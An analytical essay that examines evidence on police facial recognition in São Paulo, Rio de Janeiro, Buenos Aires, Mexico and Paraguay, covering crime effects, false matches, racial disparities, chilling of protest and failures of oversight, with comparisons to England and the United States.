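São Paulo's city government has made the fullest official case for facial recognition. By March 2026 its Smart Sampa system had led to the capture of 3,000 fugitives and of nearly 4,000 people in the act of committing a crime, according to Fernández Barrio. The city also boasted of a nearly 15% drop in robberies in 2025, according to Digital Journal's version of the same AFP report. It also cites the missing people it has found and high public approval. A 2025 advertisement, Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Maior sistema de câmeras inteligentes da América Latina*, lists more than 500 emergency calls from victims of domestic violence but doesn't explain what role face matching played in them.

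The drop in robberies is the only figure that measures crime, and it lacks a comparison with towns without the cameras. If robberies also fell by 15% there, something else probably caused the drop. Alan Fernandes, a researcher with the Brazilian Forum on Public Safety, told Brasil de Fato that arrests are a minor part of public security policy and that the city's Prisômetro counter is political marketing. But he also called Smart Sampa a good tool that needs close supervision.

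The arrests also include many people whose capture could not reduce robbery. The city puts almost half of the captured fugitives in an "other" category, and nearly all of these owe child support, according to a critical report cited by Digital Journal. On that basis, about 1,500 of the 3,000 fugitives were wanted for crimes, or fewer than 100 a month in a city of more than 11 million people. Making parents pay may help their children a great deal, but that benefit would not appear in robbery counts.

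Bruno Pantaleão and Pablo Nunes of CESeC tested the official claim in 2025. Breno de Carvalho Monteiro, a law student, describes their study in a chapter of *Internet* (Pinto, Guerra and colleagues, 2025), a volume of conference papers. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change elsewhere over the same period. If robberies fell by 15% in São Paulo and by 12% in the rest of the state (the second number is invented), the estimated effect of the cameras would be only the extra three percentage points.

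The researchers compared police stations in the city with those in the state's other municipalities, using official figures for theft, robbery, homicide, arrests in the act and arrests on warrants. They found no statistically significant effect on any of these measures between February 2024 and July 2025. The result held when they left out the towns bordering the capital, where criminals might have moved to avoid the cameras. The monthly trends showed no break after the system started.

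This study is the best evidence on crime in any of the three main cities, but its title, which translates as "Smart Sampa watches but does not protect", overstates the finding. A non-significant result could mean that the cameras did nothing or that their effect was too small for the test to detect. Monteiro gives no estimates or margins of error, so a reader can't tell whether the study rules out a 5% drop in robberies or only a much larger one.

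The timing also made an effect harder to detect, because Smart Sampa was used to search only for missing people for more than half of the study period. Some of the comparison towns may have had facial recognition too, since Brazil has hundreds of projects. A longer study that began when the search for wanted people did would be a fairer test.

The lack of any rise in warrant arrests is more surprising, since the system is meant to find wanted people. Either the guards made too few arrests, about 190 a month at first, to noticeably change the city's total, or they caught some people whom the police would soon have arrested anyway.

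Machado da Costa (2026), in *Na segurança, inteligência pode valer mais que quantidade de câmeras*, reports that surveys by the firm LCA found marked differences in efficiency between monitoring systems in the states of São Paulo, Paraná and Goiás. A system can be efficient at producing arrests without reducing crime, so this comparison doesn't settle whether the systems reduce crime.

### What Rio's police counted

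Four members of Rio de Janeiro's military police have published the most detailed figures on what happens after an alert. In *Reconhecimento Facial*, Ferreira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) analysed the force's 2024 records for the city centre, which accounted for 1,312 of the 3,145 alerts that year. They also watched operators at work and interviewed the system's managers.

| What happened after the alert | Alerts | Share of alerts | Share of stops |
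|---|---|---|---|
| Police did not find the person | 753 | 57.4% | – |
| Police arrested the person | 248 | 18.9% | 49.5% |
| Police stopped the person but found no warrant | 139 | 10.6% | 27.7% |
| Police stopped the wrong person | 106 | 8.1% | 21.2% |
| System error, with no image | 58 | 4.4% | – |
| Police released the person because of an election-period ban on arrests | 8 | 0.6% | 1.6% |

In 245 of the 501 stops (49%), the police had the wrong person or could find no warrant. The force can't see warrants from other states, so some of the 139 people without a warrant on record may have had one elsewhere. The 49% is still far higher than the rate Major Agdan Fernandes gave the state assembly, which was that 9% to 10% of stops were false positives. In the centre, false positives were 21% of stops and 8% of alerts, so he may have been quoting a share of alerts.

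The article's best-known claim is that facial recognition is 309 times as effective as traditional stops at catching fugitives. The article compares it with Segurança Presente, a neighbourhood patrol programme that stopped 53,218 people in the same area and year and enforced 86 warrants, or one for every 618 people stopped. Facial recognition led to one arrest for every two people stopped after an alert, and 618 divided by two is 309.

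The number compares the share of stops that succeed and does not measure how many fugitives police caught or crimes they prevented. It also makes the cameras look better than they are, because patrol officers stop people for many reasons besides looking for warrants, and because it leaves out the 753 alerts that did not lead police to anyone.

Still, the gap is too big to dismiss. At the patrols' arrest rate, the police would have had to stop about 153,000 people to make the 248 arrests. If officers replaced random stops with alerts, far fewer innocent people would have to show their papers. But the article doesn't show that they did, and the cameras may have added 501 stops to the usual ones.

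Warrant arrests in the area rose to 699 in 2024, the most since the series began in 2012, and facial recognition accounted for 248 of them. The other 451 are close to the yearly average for 2012–2015 (about 455) but well below the average for 2016–2019 (603), after the neighbourhood patrols began. The cameras may have taken over some arrests that officers used to make without them. Arrests also dropped during the pandemic, which makes any simple before-and-after comparison unreliable. Ferreira and colleagues decline to make one and call for studies of later years.

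They also avoid claiming that crime fell. A man arrested in the centre may have committed his robbery elsewhere in the state, so his arrest might help a neighbourhood that has no cameras. Of the 248 arrests, 148 were for unpaid child support, 42 for robbery and 13 for homicide or femicide.

### A fair test of the effect on crime

Comparing neighbourhoods with and without cameras would be misleading, because governments tend to put cameras where crime is already high. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025), a study of police crackdowns in Fortaleza, Brazil, describes the same problem for policing in general. Police go where crime rises, so a simple comparison can make it look as if police cause crime.

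Comparing whole cities would be better because it would also count the crimes that an arrest prevents elsewhere in town. A 2019 federal ordinance lets Brazil's national public security fund pay for cameras with facial recognition. If more cities apply than the fund can pay for, the ministry could draw lots to decide which go first and compare them with the cities still waiting. To separate the effect of face matching from that of ordinary video, some of the chosen cities could keep matching switched off for the first year.

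Such a study would need to cover many cities, because the effect of a hundred or so extra arrests a month is probably small. It should also count robberies through victim surveys, because people don't report every robbery to the police.

### Where the 90.5% figure comes from

The figure that 90.5% of people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil were Black is based on 42 people arrested in 2019. The Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a network of research groups that CESeC coordinates, found 151 such arrests from March to October of that year, more than half of them in Bahia and over a third in Rio de Janeiro state. The network had information on colour, or a photograph, for only 42 of the people arrested, and 38 of them were Black.

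The number has since been cited without its year or sample, as in the 2023 lawsuit against Smart Sampa that J1 Diário quotes. A better argument in the lawsuit is that São Paulo's court of accounts did not use the word "race" in its report on the tender.

The 42 people were not a random sample of those arrested, because the network depended on whoever had released a photograph or recorded a person's colour. The other 109 people may have been different. Even with a random sample of 42, the true share of Black people among those arrested could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 96%.

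The location of the arrests also affects the comparison. Brazilian statistics usually count people who describe themselves as black (*preta*) or brown (*parda*) together as Black, and by that definition about four in five residents of Bahia are Black. Weighting each state's population by its share of the 151 arrests suggests that about two-thirds of people arrested at random would have been Black. The 90.5% is well above that, so the disparity in the sample is real, but it is smaller than in a comparison with Brazil as a whole.

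São Paulo's newer figures are lower. Among arrested people whose colour the city recorded, about 60% were brown or black, compared with a little over 40% of residents. Colour is missing for about half of the arrests. Rio's police may hold better data. The records Ferreira and colleagues used have a field for the colour an officer attributed to each person, but their article gives no results from it.

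### Why arrests can't show whether the software is biased

The racial make-up of arrests depends on who has a warrant, where the cameras are, how well the software recognises each group and whom the police choose to pursue, so a single percentage can't show the effect of each factor.

Facial recognition can lead to disproportionate arrests of Black people even if the software never makes a mistake. Suppose that half of a city's residents are Black, but 70% of the people on its watchlist are. If the cameras are spread evenly, 70% of the people arrested will be Black. If the city instead puts the cameras where Black people on the list are twice as likely as the others to walk past one, the expected arrests are in the ratio of 140 to 30, and 82% of the people arrested will be Black.

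Bias in the software would mostly not show up in arrest figures, so a city's figures could look reassuring even if its software were badly biased. If the software misidentifies Black people more often, the police should stop more of them by mistake, but they release those people and the arrest figures leave them out. If it recognises Black faces less well in poor light, it will miss more Black fugitives, and the Black share of arrests will go down.

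Warrants probably explain much of the racial disparity in Brazil's facial recognition arrests. More than two-thirds of the country's prisoners are Black, and the courts that sent them to prison also issue the warrants on the police watchlist. Family courts add warrants for unpaid child support, and the reports from São Paulo and Rio don't give the colour of those debtors separately.

Camera placement is easier to check. *Surveilling Surveillance* (2021) used street-level photographs to estimate the number of cameras in different neighbourhoods and found more where most residents belong to minorities, even after accounting for zoning. Researchers could map São Paulo's cameras the same way and compare the results with census data. The São Paulo city government's second transparency report gives the number of cameras by region, but the regions are too large to show which neighbourhoods the cameras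 cover.

Miguel writes that nobody knows whether Smart Sampa reproduces racist policing, because the system is a "black box". That is true of the software, but a more accurate algorithm would settle only part of the dispute, because the people it finds would still depend on who is on the list and where the city has put its cameras. Helena Machado notes in *Imaginários tecno-autoritários na América Latina* that companies and police forces in the United States have responded to objections about race with technical fixes for bias, partly to avoid stricter rules.

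To separate the causes of racial disparities, police would have to publish the colour of everyone on the watchlist and of everyone they stop. For each group, the share of people on the list whom police arrest would show the combined effect of cameras and patrols. The number of false matches per 100,000 passers-by in each group would show whether the software makes more errors with some groups, but researchers would also have to count the passers-by in each group.

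Rio could start now by comparing the skin colour of the 106 people its officers stopped by mistake with that of the 248 they arrested. If a much larger share of those stopped by mistake were Black, the most likely cause would be the software or the operators. If the shares were similar, the watchlist and the cameras would be the first things to check.

### What 21 residents of Buenos Aires told Amnesty

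Amnesty International interviewed 21 residents of Buenos Aires between October and December 2025 about how surveillance affects them, including journalists and other media workers, human rights activists, pensioners, students and a government official. Amnesty wanted to examine the experience of people who had joined the protests near the National Congress, so it looked for people with a reason to worry about cameras. It interviewed 13 people individually and eight in groups, and four of those eight belonged to Amnesty's own youth group.

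The interviewers worked from 14 questions, using a method other researchers had used in Uganda and Zimbabwe. They asked what people knew about surveillance technology, whether they avoided protests or groups they thought the authorities were watching, and whether they censored themselves. They addressed people as members of their organisations rather than as individuals.

All 21 interviewees believed that the authorities were watching them or at least knew who they were. Ana Tapia, who marches to Congress every Wednesday with a pensioners' group, described drones hovering just above her head. Her group has changed its strategy but still protests. Bianca Abella, a photographer, said fewer people were coming to protests and some didn't want her to photograph them. Some journalists had switched to messaging apps they considered safer, and two interviewees worried that cameras could reveal which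 sources they met.

Some people stayed away from protests, but they often had other reasons besides surveillance. Matías Darabós, who records police abuses at marches, skipped some after officers kicked him. One media worker said that tear gas and beatings were a more immediate risk than surveillance, which felt abstract. Two migrants stopped going because they feared losing their immigration status, and a government protocol provides for reporting migrants who block traffic at protests. Young people who posted less online mainly blamed harassment and threats.

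Face matching on the city's cameras can't have caused any of this directly, because the SRFP was still suspended and the city told Amnesty that it wasn't using Clearview AI. The fear still has some basis. In September 2025 Patricia Bullrich, then national security minister, said that new police drones had no facial recognition and were not meant for demonstrations, although federal police had already flown one over a protest at Congress that March. In an official video filmed at a demonstration and published in February 2026, officers said that the drones' zoom makes later facial recognition easier.

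### Why the interviews don't give a rate

Amnesty writes of a "widespread belief" that the state is watching people. The interviews show that some people hold this belief and how they respond to it, but not how widespread it is. The 21 interviewees, whom a campaign group picked partly for their activism, can't represent a city of three million, and people in a group meeting hear one another's answers, which can influence their own. Amnesty also has no earlier interviews with the same people and no comparable group living without the cameras, so it can't tell how much they changed or why.

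The interviews are more useful for deciding which behaviour to measure. A researcher who had never spoken to Abella might count the people at a march but not notice that some covered their faces or asked not to appear in photographs.

An experiment on whether facial recognition deters protest would need to vary what people believe, because someone who thinks the cameras recognise faces may stay at home even if the software is off. Researchers could take a random sample of residents, truthfully tell half of them that the police can use facial recognition on recordings of protests, and then ask everyone whether they would attend a march they agreed with. That would separate the effect of surveillance from the fear of tear gas, though people don't always do what they say they will in a survey.

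If Buenos Aires restarts the SRFP, it could also measure whether people attend fewer protests. The courts require the city to explain the system in neighbourhood forums first, which would leave time to survey residents about which protests they had attended in the past year. Researchers could ask the same people again a year after the restart and compare those who regularly pass a live camera with those who don't. Some of the most frightened people would refuse to take part, so the survey would probably understate any deterrent effect.

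Researchers could also measure effects on behaviour other than protest. The teenager whom police stopped by mistake in Salvador was afraid to take the metro afterwards, and Smart Sampa has led police to people at health clinics. Clinics keep records of appointments, so comparing missed visits before and after the cameras arrived, at clinics with and without them, would be much easier than counting people who stayed away from a march.

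## Who was supposed to check, and why they did not

An inspector with access to police records could have collected most of the missing figures on errors, race and crime. Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Paraguay each had a public body responsible for at least part of that work. Their powers ranged from a specific legal mandate in Buenos Aires to little more than a right to ask questions in Brazil.

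### Buenos Aires: a commission that exists only in law

Costa notes that when the city started the SRFP in April 2019, the ministry's resolution only invited the ombudsman to audit it, under an agreement the two sides had yet to sign. The ombudsman also keeps the city's public register of personal databases, so the office already had grounds to ask what the SRFP stored.

Legislators created firmer duties in late 2020 with Law 6,339. In a request to the legislature, CELS (2022) cites two of the law's articles. Article 490 bis provides for a special commission of legislators to monitor the city's video surveillance. The amended article 490 requires the city government to account to the legislature and the ombudsman for its use of these systems.

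By then the police had stopped using the SRFP daily. During the 11 months when it scanned passengers every day, nobody outside the ministry seems to have had a specific duty to inspect it. The commission could have examined the records afterwards and might have found in 2021 what court-appointed experts found in 2022.

The legislature had still not formed the commission in August 2026, according to JURIST's *Amnesty International decries Argentina’s expanding AI surveillance as tool of social control*. ADC (2022) and other groups had asked it to do so in April 2022, after learning that the city had requested data on more than 7.5 million people. JURIST also reports that the ombudsman's office never filed the reports the law required. According to CELS, however, it was the city government that had to report to the ombudsman. The two accounts may concern different reports. The ombudsman did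 later describe wrongful detentions.

RENAPER, the national registry that supplied the photographs, also had a chance to check. According to Ministerio Público Fiscal, RENAPER's agreement with the city required officials to destroy the data once they no longer needed it and to record the destruction in front of a RENAPER representative. Those records can be read without technical training, and they would show how much of the data the city still held after almost ten million requests.

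### Brazil: the data protection law leaves out the police

Brazil's general data protection law, in force since 2020, does not apply to data that the state processes solely for public security. Congress left that to a separate law, which it had not passed by 2025. The national data protection authority, ANPD, can issue opinions and recommendations on police data and is supposed to ask police forces for impact assessments. Its 2024 publication on biometrics was a general study, not an inspection of a city's system.

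Because of the word "solely", a lawyer could argue that the general law covers some uses of Smart Sampa. The plan for the system included sharing images with traffic and ambulance staff, and it also searches for missing people. But the appeal ruling on the São Paulo metro suggests that judges may accept an operator's stated security purpose.

São Paulo's municipal court of accounts reviewed the Smart Sampa tender, but the review ended before any camera had matched a face. Now that the system is running, the auditors could examine what the city gets for the money and how many alerts the operators reject.

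The Senate passed a general AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies was still holding hearings on it in September 2025. The Senate's version prohibits live biometric identification in public places but allows it for several purposes, including searching for missing people and carrying out arrest warrants. Those two exceptions cover nearly everything São Paulo says it does with face matching. The bill would therefore affect Smart Sampa mainly through the duties it attaches to permitted uses, such as impact assessments.

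### Mexico: agencies could excuse themselves

Mexico's 2017 data protection law for public bodies required an agency to do an impact assessment before it began intensive processing of personal data. The agency had to submit the assessment to the national or state transparency authority, which could make recommendations. But the agency could skip the assessment if it judged that doing one might undermine the purpose of the system, a claim that a police force trying to catch fugitives could easily make.

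Aguascalientes did not do the required study, and the State of Mexico had not said whether it had one for its World Cup plan. For years, Coahuila called its system a test, which may have made the requirement seem less urgent.

Mexico abolished its national transparency authority, INAI, in 2025 and gave its data protection work to a federal ministry. INAI had reopened the dispute over C5's answers about the Central de Abasto cameras. Oversight is now weaker for federal projects, such as the Navy-controlled cameras planned for Mexico City's airport, because the ministry and the Navy both answer to the president.

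### Paraguay: the law will arrive after the cameras

Paraguay does not expect to apply its new general data protection law until late 2027. According to TEDIC, the police and the interior ministry were preparing in mid-2026 to introduce facial recognition at stadiums before the football season resumed. If they kept to that schedule, the cameras could run for more than a year before the law is applied.

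An ordinary auditor could have investigated the earlier street cameras. TEDIC (2025) called the results of the police's facial recognition since 2018 ambiguous and found tendering so opaque that it created conditions for corruption. An auditor would have needed only the accounts to ask why a fund for telephone services had paid for police cameras.

A regulator that waited for complaints might receive few. Paulo González, a sociologist who works with organised football supporters, told TEDIC that the supporters have lived with identity checks and police controls for years and do not always see facial recognition as a new threat.

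### Did the inspectors lack the skills?

One explanation is that oversight bodies did not have the capacity to audit facial recognition. This holds only if checking such a system takes scarce skills and data, the oversight bodies lacked them, and they would otherwise have found the problems.

Some measurements do require scarce skills. Testing how often the software misses wanted people takes volunteers, their photographs and a careful plan. Comparing errors between groups takes a very large sample. If the software makes one false match per 100,000 faces, a tester needs about a million passers-by to see ten errors, and several times as many to compare men with women or one ethnic group with another.

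Counting false alerts is easier. Police in Western Australia reported nine incorrect alerts and 122 arrests after checking about 1.38 million faces in five months of live use, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). That is about one incorrect alert per 153,000 faces. Civil Liberties Australia was able to dispute how the police calculated the error rate because they had published the numbers. São Paulo could easily publish the same numbers.

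A competent database administrator could have spotted the worst problems in Buenos Aires without knowing how face matching works: the gaps in the record numbers, the suspicious account names and most of the mismatches with CONARC.

Some of the oversight bodies probably lacked skilled staff. A small town's ombudsman is unlikely to employ a statistician. But that explanation is much less convincing for Buenos Aires, which had professional auditors. *Defensoría del Pueblo de la CABA* (2023), by the Auditoría General de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires, audits the ombudsman's register of personal databases. The Auditoría later examined the city's number-plate readers, which run on the same company's platform as the SRFP, and could have looked at the SRFP's access logs too.

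Outside help was also available. The city had an audit agreement with the University of La Plata, and the airport security police had experts who could examine the database. Mexico had a specialised national authority until 2025, but that authority did not get the states to produce their impact assessments.

The Buenos Aires commission never met, so its failure to find the problems is not evidence that inspectors needed more skill or better equipment. Once Judge Gallardo ordered access, the experts delivered their report less than three months after he suspended the SRFP.

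A lack of skills did limit what the court learned after that. The experts did not measure the false match rate, and a statistician could have warned Judge Liberatori against adding two overlapping counts. The appeal court now requires a test for unequal effects before the software can restart, and that will need people who know how to do it. More money for auditors would therefore help, but mainly where they already have access.

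### Access, law, secrecy and votes

Four other explanations fit parts of the record better, though none of them fits every case.

| Explanation | Where it fits best | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors had no access | Buenos Aires, where the supplier controlled the source code | São Paulo, where the court of accounts had the tender papers but checked only the purchase |
| No law required a check | Brazil, where the data protection law exempts policing | Buenos Aires, where the law has provided for a commission since 2020 |
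| Officials could invoke secrecy | Paraguay and Coahuila | São Paulo, which publishes its threshold and some errors |
| Arrest totals win votes | São Paulo and Buenos Aires | Paraguay, where the police recorded only one alert in 2023 and the state still fought disclosure |

Recent rules can also lack a legal duty to check. In July 2024 Argentina's security ministry created an AI unit and authorised it to use real-time facial recognition on camera footage. JURIST reports that the resolution sets no limits on how long the unit can keep data or who can see it, and provides for no independent oversight. The ministry wrote those rules itself, five years after the SRFP started and two years after a court suspended it.

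Secrecy exemptions can make a legal duty useless, because an inspector who has to argue for every document may run out of time or money. TEDIC spent six years in court over one request. National security exceptions have limited what Argentina's government tells outsiders. Those exceptions apply to public requests and need not apply to an inspector, who can read a police protocol without publishing it.

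Political incentives may explain why nobody in Buenos Aires formed the commission. Caeiro argues that governments in the region adopt facial recognition partly to show voters that they are acting on crime. When the SRFP reached the railways, the national transport minister said that 82% of passengers already felt safe on trains and that the technology would make them feel even safer. A government can make people feel safer this way even if the watchlist is inaccurate. The mayor's coalition, the largest group in the legislature, was among those who could have set up the commission, but it had little to gain from publicising mistakes.

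This is an inference about motive, and São Paulo complicates it. The city's leaders also campaign on arrest totals, yet they disclosed 211 cases in which people were released at police stations. Politics may affect which numbers officials display, such as the captures on the Prisômetro, more than whether they publish data at all.

In all four countries, the checks depended on the cooperation of the government under inspection. Legislators from the governing coalition had to help form the commission in Buenos Aires. Mexican agencies could decide that they did not need to assess themselves. Paraguay's ministries held the documents that TEDIC needed, and São Paulo chose which alerts to count. Gallardo got further because he could order the city to open its computers. The checks therefore failed more from lack of access than from lack of skill, but officials could refuse access only because the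 laws were weak and refusing had few consequences.

### What richer states found when they looked

If money and skills were the main obstacle, richer states should oversee police facial recognition much better. In England and Wales, the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, can require forces to provide information and let inspectors into their premises. Its inspection of retrospective facial recognition, published in November 2026, did not cover live systems.

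The inspectorate could at least say how much the police used the technology. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026. About 74% returned at least one possible match, but this does not show how many matches were correct.

According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage, the inspectors found that some investigators didn't know a match was intelligence to follow up, not evidence. Some officers made too few further enquiries, which led to inappropriate action in a small number of cases. Users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, and forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. CaraComp adds that police did not always log their searches, so a person could become a suspect without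 a record of why.

These problems resemble those in Rio and Aracaju, where officers had the information to clear someone but kept treating him as a fugitive. They also undermine the common official defence that training and established procedures protect the public. A UK government summary, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID*, expressed confidence in those safeguards after laboratory tests found bias in the algorithm that British police were using. But the government also asked the inspectorate to check, and the inspectors found officers who had not understood the most basic rule.

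Britain's better-funded regulators have had trouble getting information too. In December 2025 the data protection regulator, the ICO, said it had only just learned of the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The regulator could have hired more engineers and still not known about the test result, because nobody had shared it.

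Britain's oversight of police facial recognition also has gaps that seem similar to those in Buenos Aires. The biometrics commissioner's post stood empty for almost a year, and the surveillance camera post for longer, until William Webster took over both in November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. Five bodies shared the work, an arrangement the government called inefficient. The inspectors found that no comprehensive law governs the technology.

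Inspectors may also have goals besides catching errors. In 2025 the same inspectorate had urged forces to make full use of retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. An inspectorate can promote a technology and still want police to use it properly, but it may then find it harder to recommend that they stop using it.

Jacksonville, Florida, is a clearer case of human failure. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) attributes the arrests to police who treated candidate matches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest in the United States, when they should have investigated further. Laboratory tests by NIST, the US standards agency, are the main public source on the accuracy of these products, but even an excellent test would not have stopped an officer from arresting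 the first plausible candidate on a list.

The public in England still learned more than the public in any of the four Latin American countries, and without a lawsuit. English inspectors had the skills and the right to enter, and they published what they found. The comparison suggests that skilled inspectors with access can inform the public about misuse, but that preventing it also takes training and consequences for officers who ignore the rules.

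### Should cities ban it or regulate it?

Amnesty International wants Argentina to ban remote biometric recognition for mass surveillance, JURIST reports, and AlSur also favours a ban. A ban's main practical advantage is that a weak oversight body does not have to decide how many errors are acceptable. The long suspension of the SRFP suggests that a ban can hold when a court enforces it.

Supporters of the cameras object that a ban would give up real benefits, including finding fugitives and missing people in São Paulo. The evidence that the cameras reduce crime is weak, but a crime study would not measure the benefit to a family whose missing relative is found. However, an exception for missing people would keep most of the infrastructure in place, and the police could then extend the list.

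A ban would also need inspectors. Buenos Aires says it is not using the Clearview AI licence it bought during the suspension, and somebody would have to examine its computers to confirm that. Political support is another problem. Caeiro wrote in 2022 that bans did not appear to be open for debate in the region, and São Paulo has since reported 91% approval for Smart Sampa.

Caeiro prefers stronger safeguards where police already use the technology. She bases this on the SRFP and a 2020 pilot in São Paulo, where she found obscure purchasing, weak legal grounds and no proper study of human rights effects. She finds the arguments for a ban compelling, but thinks better regulation is more likely than a ban and preferable to continued use without adequate safeguards. She mainly compares regulation with the present situation, so she does not show that it would work better than a ban that police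 obeyed.

Caeiro's proposal is also stricter than "regulated use" may sound. She wants governments to avoid "no-go zones", including the indiscriminate live scanning that was common in Buenos Aires. Read literally, that would rule out Smart Sampa's routine scanning of everyone who passes its cameras. It would leave retrospective searches and perhaps live searches at a particular place for a particular reason, so much of her disagreement with those who want a ban is about these narrower uses.

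The strongest objection to regulation is that Buenos Aires already tried it. The SRFP had a legal limit on who could be listed, and later a commission to monitor it, but neither prevented the abuses. A new law could make a badly run system look legitimate without changing what happens in the monitoring centre. A moratorium, the other route Caeiro considers, would address part of this problem by keeping the cameras off until the safeguards exist. Paraguay could easily do this at its stadiums by waiting until its data protection law is in operation.

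Independent audits are the most direct response to the capacity argument. A bill published by Argentina's lower house (Cámara de Diputados, 2025) would define an algorithmic audit as an independent technical evaluation of how a system works, its accuracy, its biases and whether it complies with the law. But the provinces and the city of Buenos Aires, which run most of the street cameras, would be covered only if they chose to join, and those most worried about an audit would have the most reason to stay out.

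In November 2026, the British government announced in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that it would write new safeguards into law and create an independent watchdog. That would address the inspectors' complaint about the missing legal framework, but a watchdog can still be left without a head or a budget, as the vacant commissioner posts show.

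The appeal ruling in Buenos Aires creates a better incentive, because the city cannot restart the SRFP until the oversight bodies are working. A legislature could extend this rule to systems that are already running, so permission to match faces would lapse whenever the inspector's post was vacant, an annual report was late or the police refused access to the logs. Officials who want the arrests would then have a reason to fill the post. They could still appoint a friendly inspector, so the law should also require the test results to be published and let residents challenge them in court.
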